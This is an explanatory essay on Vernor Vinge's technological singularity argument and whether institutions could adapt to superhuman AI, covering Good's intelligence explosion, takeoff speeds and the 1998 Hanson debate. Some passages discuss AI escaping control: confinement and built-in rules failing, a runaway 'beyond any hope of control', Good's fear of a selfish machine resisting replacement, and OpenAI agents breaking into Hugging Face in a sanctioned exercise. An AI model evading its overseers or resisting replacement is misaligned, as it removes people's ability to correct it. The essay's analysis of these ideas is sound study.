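# Vinge's technological singularity argument and whether society can adapt in time

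## Where the idea came from and what the words mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, and those minds begin to drive further progress. People who expect it usually think that change would then come much faster, and that nobody living before it can foresee much of what comes after. If they are right, a practical question is whether governments, employers, courts and ordinary people would have time to adjust.

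The best-known version of the argument comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he published his first story in 1965 and was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. Both careers contributed to the idea, which he reached partly because, as a novelist, he could no longer imagine a believable far future.

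### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In the obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

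That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it does not mention thinking machines. Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, gave no date for the conversation and no reasons for the conclusion. His wording doesn't make clear which of the two men stated it, though later writers credit von Neumann.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would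 ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument takes three sentences, and most of the later dispute is about one step in it. He argued that a machine could design a better machine, but he gave no rate of improvement, which leaves open how much better the new machine would be, how soon it would arrive, and whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last.

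Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His prediction about the method was more accurate. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Three years before that paper, Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, and he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations.

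Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a 900-word opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the piece, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed this idea already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to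 stay intelligible.

Vinge came across Ulam's sentence later, while looking for precursors, and distinguished his own idea from von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress that advances until nobody can follow it, whereas Vinge thought the cause had to be a mind smarter than a human one. He set out the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

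### What mathematicians and physicists mean by a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x* is 10 when *x* is 0.1, 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and undefined when *x* is 0. An *essential* singularity, the phrase in Ulam's memoir, is a more extreme kind. Near one, a function takes practically every value again and again instead of heading steadily for infinity, so there is no trend to follow. Both men knew the technical term, but it is unclear whether they meant it technically.

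Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. No light escapes from inside the black hole's outer boundary, which is called the event horizon. A Long Now Foundation page on Vinge's metaphor quotes Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity.

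The metaphor combines two easily confused ideas, that something becomes infinite and that a description of the world stops working. When a formula gives an infinite answer, physicists mostly conclude that it doesn't hold in that range, and they don't expect to find an infinite object there. Vinge borrowed the second idea. In 1993 he called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded", which can happen without anything becoming infinite.

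### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). His division is still the most useful. For each school he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil makes such predictions. According to a UC Riverside page, he expects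 the singularity around 2045 and defines it as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

Yudkowsky put Vinge in a second school, which he named the *event horizon*. This school holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form holds that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart. For example, a person must play as well as a chess computer to know where it will move. Vinge told Reason magazine that events after such a point are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

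Good's argument is called the *intelligence explosion*, and Yudkowsky counted himself an advocate of it. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop becomes a runaway process, moving at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches any physical limit.

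Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that no such description is possible, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which holds that progress would have outpaced Moore's law long before 2099.

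A person can also hold any one of the claims and reject the other two. If technology has sped up for ten thousand years because more people with better tools keep working on it, and this continues without ever producing a mind above the human level, then change accelerates with no explosion and no particular barrier to prediction. If a laboratory builds one superhuman machine after a century of slow progress, and nobody, including the machine, can find a way to improve it, then there is no acceleration or explosion, but people would still struggle to predict what the machine will do. An explosion could also begin after a long period of little progress, and some of its results might be foreseeable; Yudkowsky's own strong claim is a forecast of where an explosion leads.

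In practice, writers pick one meaning and leave the rest. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter defending the intelligence explosion, first put aside several other claims popularly attached to the word "singularity". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers kept the word and used it for Good's explosion, which he said was now often known by that name. Yudkowsky belonged to Good's camp but held that the original meaning was Vinge's.

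Vinge does not fit neatly into this scheme. In the 1993 essay he wrote that superhumanity "is the essence of the Singularity", but he later called the "intellectual runaway" its essence too. His argument relies on both, but only the runaway requires Good's loop, since superhumanity requires just a smarter mind. Evidence against a runaway would therefore weaken only part of his argument. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is the point at which greater than human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of human affairs stop working. The intelligence explosion is one account of how the world would get there and what would happen next.

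### Kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve. Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same *amount* in each equal stretch of time, and exponential when it is multiplied by the same *factor*, though people often use "exponential" to mean only "fast". In exponential growth, the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, stays constant. For example, savings at 7 per cent interest double about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking.

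The table below shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 every ten years | Exponential: doubles every ten years | Faster than exponential: doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
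| 18.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

For the first ten years, an observer would have trouble telling the three apart. Linear and exponential growth are still close at year 20, but after a century the linear quantity is 11 and the exponential one is 1,024. The quantity in the last column doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These times never add up to more than 20 years, so the quantity exceeds any given number before year 20. Mathematicians call this a singularity, the same kind of problem as dividing by zero.

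No real quantity can become infinite by a particular date, because energy, materials or time for experiments will run short first and growth will slow. Shrinking doubling times don't always lead to such a date, even in theory. If the doublings took 10 years, then 5, then 3⅓, then 2½ (ten divided by one, two, three, four and so on), growth would outpace any exponential, but the quantity would never become infinite because those times add up without limit.

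An ordinary exponential curve has no singular point. The moment when it seems to take off depends on how one draws the graph, and a graph drawn ten years later on a suitable scale shows the same bend ten years further on. Vinge's scenario needs ordinary exponential growth only in the period before the singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, says that exponential growth in hardware must continue at least long enough to create humanity's successors. Anything singular about the curve would come after that.

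Progress might accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the development of their successors, which then contribute more. The definition is broad enough to include a programming assistant that helps engineers build the next assistant a little sooner, with people still doing most of the work. An intelligence explosion is much larger, and recursive self-improvement can continue without ever producing one.

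Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction illustrates the difference. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off on average. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, and the process keeps growing until something outside it intervenes. The pace also depends on the generation time, which is how long each round takes. If each round took five years, society would have plenty of time to adapt even if the process never died out.

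### The claims of 2026

People have used the word loosely since at least 1989. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a story from that year in which the Singularity is a time when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, with no superhuman mind involved. The change in 2026 was that leaders of technology companies were saying the singularity had already begun. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, was saying so in January. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now in the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and spoke of "the foothills".

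In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in July that none of the executives had defined the term and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked them to. He then tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off and mostly choose not to out of greed. Even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise. He said that humans have clearly not undergone the merger with AI through brain implants that Kurzweil expects. He also thought that the future has not become impossible to foresee, though he gave little argument for this. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current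 systems could do no more than two of them.

He is right about the missing definitions, and his answer is hard to dispute under Good's definition. But his tests are incomplete. A working off switch is compatible with all three of Yudkowsky's core claims, and recursive self-improvement can start long before any machine outdoes every expert at everything. Someone who says the singularity has begun may mean only that recursive self-improvement is under way, which is a claim about how AI companies do their research that we can check against evidence.

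Altman seems to mean something weaker still. He called the transition part of "one crazy exponential", with no single decisive tipping point. That fairly describes accelerating change, but Good and Vinge were both describing a break in the curve.

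## Vinge's 1993 argument, step by step

Vinge argued for such a break in his March 1993 essay. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He gives reasons for some steps of the argument but only briefly mentions others. He never states outright that people would run out of time to prepare, although this step matters most to the question of whether society can adapt.

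He did not number his premises. In order, they are:

1. Technology could produce superhuman intelligence by four routes: AI, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, or biological improvement of the human intellect. He lists the routes without defending each one, but argues that having several makes success more likely.
2. Computer hardware will keep improving at its long-established rate. He argues this from the past trend.
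3. Superhuman intelligence will therefore arrive within thirty years, and he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. This is a judgement that he bases largely on the hardware trend.
4. Once superhuman minds drive progress, it will go much faster. He argues this by analogy with evolution.
5. Those minds will create still more intelligent ones, in less time. He asserts this.
6. Competition will defeat any attempt at prohibition. He gives a reason but no evidence.
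7. Human preparation will be too slow. He implies this in several remarks about speed, surprise and governments.

### Routes, hardware and dates

Vinge offers the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is sound if one route can fail without the others failing. Suppose each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of success. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one route would succeed would be about 76 per cent. If all four depended on the same breakthrough, and succeeded or failed with it, the probability would still be 30 per cent. Vinge says that all the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, so they are not independent. In notes written in 2003 for an annotated reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

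In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Vinge added a fifth route, according to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. This was "digital Gaia", in which the small processors embedded in everyday objects together amount to a superhuman being. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) called the variety of routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another, many without knowing it.

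Vinge says that most of the controversy about AI is over whether a machine can match a person. He also claims, without defending it, that if a machine can, there is "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent machines soon afterwards. One possible reason is that a program as capable as a person could run on faster hardware. It would then think faster than a person, though not necessarily better.

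Dating the event from the hardware trend requires an estimate of how far computers are from the power of a human brain, and experts in the early 1990s disagreed enormously about that. Vinge describes a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority there thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of a human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of 1,000 takes about 15 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about 50. So the date was uncertain by decades even if the trend held steady. Vinge's window is close to the majority's estimate,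 though he does not say he derived it from that.

Vinge didn't think that matching the brain's hardware would be enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. Some critics argue that no computer could think, however powerful. Vinge named two of them, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and called their arguments widely respected, but he did not answer them. He reported only that participants in a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" generally agreed that minds can exist in non-biological material, and he acknowledged that the title made their agreement unsurprising.

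Ten years later Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest objection, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise it into a mind. He proposed a half-joking law to describe this failure, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve rises with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would therefore improve software by the same fixed amount. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear progress in what computers can do, and runaway progress would need some other source.

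Vinge named specific years because a friend, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He repeated the window in 2003 and 2010. His shorter forecast has failed. The abstract mentions only the "technological means", but in the body of the essay he predicts the creation of superhuman intelligence itself within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, when no machine came close to outdoing the best people across nearly all intellectual work. The window to 2030 is still open. If no superhuman machine exists by then, his reliance on the hardware trend will look mistaken, but his claims about what such machines would do could still be right.

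### Why progress would speed up

Vinge's main argument for acceleration is a comparison with natural selection. Animals can adapt to problems, he says, but often no faster than natural selection works. If a species' climate turns cold, for example, animals with slightly thicker fur leave more young, and after many generations the whole species has thicker coats. The only test of a coat is whether its owner survives the winter, so "the world acts as its own simulator". A person can imagine the same winter in advance, mentally test a few kinds of clothing and sew a coat within the week. Vinge estimates that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would, he argues, make the future as different from the human past as people are from animals.

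The comparison makes his claim more plausible because it shows that a new way of solving problems has sped up change enormously at least once. But people gained that speed by testing ideas in their heads instead of in the world, and some questions still require real-world tests. A superhuman chemist might design a better drug in an afternoon and then have to wait ten years to learn whether it is safe over that period. Vinge does not ask how much research requires this kind of waiting.

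By 2010 Vinge thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better precedent. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life forms appeared over millions of years, and he thought the coming era might bring as much variety and change in decades. That would be fast for evolution, but it would give a society much longer to react than the "blink of an eye" he had written of in 1993.

Vinge justifies the step from one superhuman mind to the next by saying "there seems no reason" why progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale, which leaves doubters to find a reason. His only support for the claim is a quotation from Good, who gave no rate either. The argument works only if a smarter designer's advantage grows faster than the difficulty of the next design. Suppose each new mind is twice as good at research as the last, but its successor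 is four times as hard to design. Each generation then takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though the machines keep getting smarter.

### Faster minds and higher minds

Vinge uses "superhuman" for two very different things. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. In his example, it thinks a million times faster than the people around it, which would give it roughly 2,700 years of thinking time every day. He expected such a mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time but did not explain why. The reason may be in a later passage, where he says that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

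Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind. To show how this differs from speed alone, Vinge asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. Would a thousand years of a dog's life add up to any human insight? He clearly expects the answer no, since the dog would only get more time for the thoughts that dogs can have. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but guesses that such minds could communicate far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

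The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters because different parts of the argument rely on each. Vinge's comparison of natural selection with human foresight is about speed, so it needs only weak superhumanity. At a million times human speed, a team of engineers could do a decade of design work in about five minutes, before a regulator could review their application. Vinge's claim that old models of human affairs would stop working relies more on strong superhumanity, as does the question of whether anyone can predict the world that follows. Society could therefore run out of time to adapt even if the new minds thought much as people do.

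Vinge also writes that without superhuman minds he would expect "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end of progress. The remark about a glut is only one sentence, but it is the closest he comes in the essay to discussing how a society takes up new technology. He seems to assume that in ordinary progress, inventions arrive faster than people can understand them, pay for them and find uses for them. He made this assumption plainer in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He quoted "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially, and blamed the failure of merely human minds to keep up. Vinge therefore agreed with those who think that people absorb technology slowly, but he thought this would stop mattering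 once the minds that made the inventions could also put them to use.

### Competition and control

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all. He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. His one example of such a law is the fictional ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

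The reasoning is plausible for a single small advance. A company that refuses a better design tool loses business to a rival that uses it. But the whole conclusion follows only if the advantage outweighs the fear at every stage, including the last, and no group of countries is strong enough to enforce a ban on the rest. Vinge offers no historical cases on either point, so this premise needs testing against what states and companies have done.

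It is also a claim about whether the Singularity will happen, not when. A ban that broke down after twenty years would prove Vinge right, but it would still give people twenty more years to prepare.

Another hope was to build superhuman machines and keep them under control. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could use such machines safely if rules or physical barriers restrained them. Vinge thought confinement impractical because the people in charge would think so much more slowly than the machine. He doubted built-in rules partly because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous unrestricted versions. He does not show that safe rules would have to reduce ability so much. If they reduced it only a little, competitors would have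 much less reason to leave them out.

### Why people would run out of time

Vinge says almost nothing about legislatures, courts, schools or employers, so the case that they would be too slow has to be inferred from passages on other subjects. He expects the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wonders what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it. He thinks the triggering event will probably surprise even the researchers involved, who may have been adjusting a few parameters in previously unresponsive models. He calls the result a runaway "beyond any hope of control". And if competition would make a ban ineffective, governments cannot gain time by forbidding the work.

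Together, these claims imply the last step. An institution has to notice a change, agree on a response and carry it out. If a parliament needs two years to do that and the whole transition takes two months, with no clear warning, the response comes after the transition is over. The conclusion depends heavily on the transition being that short. If it took twenty years, the same parliament could pass a law, see it fail and replace it several times.

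In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that whether planning makes any difference may depend on whether the takeoff is hard or soft. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. He thought this would be very difficult to plan for, and that the worst version would be the end of an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours. A soft takeoff takes decades or perhaps more than a century, which leaves time for planning and careful experiments.

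Two years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he described a hard takeoff as taking perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one as taking years. A three-year transition is therefore soft by the 2005 description but neither hard nor soft by the 2003 one. It would be the difficult case for a government, which would have time to see what was happening but perhaps not to do much about it.

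Vinge was hopeful about soft takeoffs, but he considered a hard one plausible and even likely. In the *IEEE Spectrum* essay, as Gizmodo quotes it, he imagined a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. One reason he gave for taking this seriously was malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. But Slammer only copied itself onto existing computers, so it shows how fast a finished program can spread, not how fast a mind can improve. His other reason was the rise of humans, who changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. That supports a large increase in speed, but not a transition within hours, since early humans took many generations to spread.

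In 1993, Vinge thought preparation could still help. He called people "the initiators" and wrote that they can set initial conditions that make events go less badly, just as a small push can start an avalanche. He admitted that the right push might not be obvious. On his account, anything that will help has to be in place before the runaway begins.

### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge expected intelligence amplification, or IA, to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. IA means making people more capable by connecting them better to computers and to each other. He argued that the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in humans, so adding to a person should be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one. Any improvement in how people find and share information counts as IA, so it was already well under way in 1993. Vinge thought that a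 person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Most of the projects he suggested were modest. He wanted programs that let people use their intuition on problems normally left to machines, decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, network access that did not tie people to one spot, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. (While preparing the 2003 notes, he found that Good had proposed such teams in 1965.) He thought the internet was moving fastest and might lead to the Singularity first. Direct links to the brain were further off. He wrote that a connection carrying even 100 bits per second would help people after a stroke. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

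Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer than AI, but he ended up sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options. He worried about the human part. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. An internet that woke up together with all of humanity would be more equal, but he noted that people could see this as a nightmare too.

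In 2005 Vinge was somewhat more hopeful. He thought intelligence amplification might not slow the transition but could help researchers keep up with events and retain some control over them. To reduce the danger, he wanted much more public research, because nobody could ban secret military work, and he wanted as many people as possible to benefit. By 2010 he thought the safety of extreme amplification depended on its pace. He did not think it would be especially safe if it came abruptly, but he pointed out that it could also happen gradually.

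He also noticed a limit that weakens the case for IA. There are only a few billion people, however good their networks are, while machines have much more room to grow. If machines keep improving and people do not, people contribute less and less to the partnership. This has largely happened in chess, where programs are now so much better than the best players that a human partner adds little. Phones, search engines and chatbots amplify people in Vinge's broad sense, but so far machines have improved much faster than people's connections to them, and his guess that IA would be the easier route looks wrong.

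### The signs he expected

Vinge expected to see symptoms as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did anything truly productive and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. It seemed to him that an idea that once took decades to enter the culture now took about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other creative people would face the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. Comic-book writers, for example, were already worrying about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. The idea of the Singularity would itself become commonplace.

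Vinge made small changes to the text within the year. In the symposium version, he wrote that "we are seeing" true technological unemployment arrive. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for that winter's *Whole Earth Review*, he turned this into a prediction and dropped the remark about eighteen months.

Vinge also imagined what people would notice if no Singularity were coming. In the early 2000s, hardware performance would begin to level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind each new generation. They would have very powerful machines that they could not improve further, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In later talks, he added that large software projects would fail so badly that money could not hide it. Customers would then stop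 wanting faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down. Simple, regular components such as data storage would be the last to stagnate.

The table grades these signs as of October 2026. A sign is a hit if it has clearly appeared and a miss if it has not. A miss in the "no Singularity" rows therefore favours Vinge's main forecast.

| Sign | Would point to | Grade | Reason |
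|---|---|---|---|
| Automation reaches higher-level work | Singularity | Hit | AI systems write software, translate and draft documents, though they take over tasks more often than whole jobs |
| The Singularity becomes a commonplace notion | Singularity | Hit | Heads of large technology companies use the word in public |
| True technological unemployment | Singularity | Miss so far | Automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment |
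| Only a small elite does productive work | Singularity | Too vague | He does not define "truly productive" |
| Radical ideas become normal faster | Singularity | Too vague | He gives no measure beyond his own impression |
| Other creative fields meet the writers' difficulty | Singularity | Too vague | Image generators have made spectacle cheap, but he does not say what would count |
| Hardware levels off in the early 2000s | No Singularity | Miss | The fastest computers went from about 60 billion calculations a second in 1993 to over a billion billion in 2022 |
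| Engineers cannot automate complex hardware design | No Singularity | Miss | Software does most of the detailed layout of modern chips |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | No Singularity | Miss | AI companies are spending record sums on chips |
| Large software projects fail spectacularly | No Singularity | Too vague | Some always do, and he gives no rate |
| Nothing "wakes up" | No Singularity | Too vague | He gives no test for waking up |

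The hardware forecast is the easiest to check because it included a date and a cause. Processor clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, and most later gains came from running many processors in parallel, but total computing power kept growing. This rules out the failure Vinge described, in which hardware stalls for lack of automated design. Machines could still fall short of superhuman intelligence for other reasons, even as hardware improved.

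The two correct predictions are weak evidence for a Singularity. Automation could spread to increasingly skilled work for decades without any machine surpassing the best people at everything, and an idea can become commonplace without being true.

Vinge did better with a trend he identified later. In the 2003 notes, he advised readers to watch how well programmers handled large projects and how far they got in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. In his 2005 USENIX talk, he expected such models, including neural networks, to turn programming partly into training and teaching. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on thousands of chips at once. Vinge also expected this kind of software to waste computing resources in ways that would be hard to trace, and asked what would happen if people trusted it with life-critical work.

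## Whether the world after superhuman AI can be predicted

Vinge urged people to set good initial conditions before the runaway began, but he also held that nobody can know what comes after it. These positions are hard to reconcile. If nobody can foresee anything about the later world, nobody can tell which initial conditions would help, so preparing is guesswork.

In its strong form, the claim is that people living before the Singularity can foresee nothing about the world after it. In its weak form, they cannot foresee the particular things a smarter mind will do, but they may still know something about the results. Vinge's wording shifted between the two. In a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which *Vinge law* reproduces, he describes a place where extrapolation fails and "new models must be applied", and then says that the world will pass beyond our understanding.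 These statements conflict, because new models would be useless if nobody could understand anything about that world.

### The 1998 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, organised a public discussion of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them in writing (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Two weeks of open discussion followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. Fifteen selected posts contain many of the main exchanges (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

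Hanson had been arguing about prediction on the list since July. Another member thought that if a singularity came before 2098, a 1998 forecast about that year would be essentially no better than one made in 1898. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that one forecast beats another if it gives a higher probability to what actually happens, so a forecaster doesn't need to be certain of anything. He imagined an ancestor in 1898 guessing the number, weight and lifespan of the family's descendants in 2098. Suppose the ancestor gave a one-in-a-million chance that the descendants would weigh nothing because they were software, and Hanson gave one in a hundred. Neither would have expected it, but if it happened, Hanson would have given the right answer 10,000 times the probability the ancestor did.

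He is right about what makes a forecast better, but a forecast can improve enormously and still be too vague to plan around.

Three days later, Hanson added that knowledge of the future builds up gradually, so he saw no point beyond which people know nothing. For example, banking experts already know things that are relevant to banking after a singularity. Prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks, and Hanson wanted a reason to expect extra difficulty starting at a particular date. One plausible reason is that most forecasts about society rely on how people behave, and that evidence loses much of its value once people no longer make the important decisions.

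Hanson's better examples therefore involve constraints that would apply to any decision-maker. One is in his March 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation, whose abstract appears in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Suppose some colonists wait 100 years at each star before sending out new ships, and others wait 1,000. After enough time the first group will hold almost the whole frontier, whatever either group believes or enjoys, so an observer could predict this without understanding their minds. But the argument applies only when there are many independent colonists and a great deal of time. Selection would have little effect if one power controlled all expansion, or in the first ten years.

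The answer from economics is more mixed. A June 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* describes two ways in which the supply of investment can limit growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they will put off spending only for a return. In a possible fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits it. Impatience is a human trait that machines might not share, but even machines can't invest more wealth than exists.

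Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, also denied that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible. He argued that psychology, computer science and related fields already let people imagine many kinds of possible minds and ask which would be built and spread. He expected foresight to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities". He quoted another list member, Damien Sullivan, who thought the idea of an incomprehensible AI was close to incoherent. AI research relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper counts as such a computer, so a person could in principle follow any program's reasoning.

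In practice, following a machine's work step by step would take a person far too long. If the machine performs a billion steps a second, a person who works through one step a second would need about 32 years to follow one second of its work.

Hanson later attempted such a forecast, describing a society of "ems", which are human brains scanned and run as software. Wescott's profile of Hanson describes one class of em that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and has a robotic body about two millimetres tall. Hanson can be this specific because ems are copies of people, so psychology and economics still apply to them. In Vinge's terms, ems are only weakly superhuman, so the forecast is of little use for predicting what minds of a higher kind would do.

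### What each side conceded

Vinge conceded more than his reputation suggests. In his written replies, he said he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He still intuitively favoured the strong form of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, and that the rest might be vast unconscious machinery. Such a creature would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He also accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen had identified clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach.

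Vinge was prepared to defend a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. Hanson had asked him to rebuke fans who treated the Singularity as the end of all analysis. Vinge did not rebuke them, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

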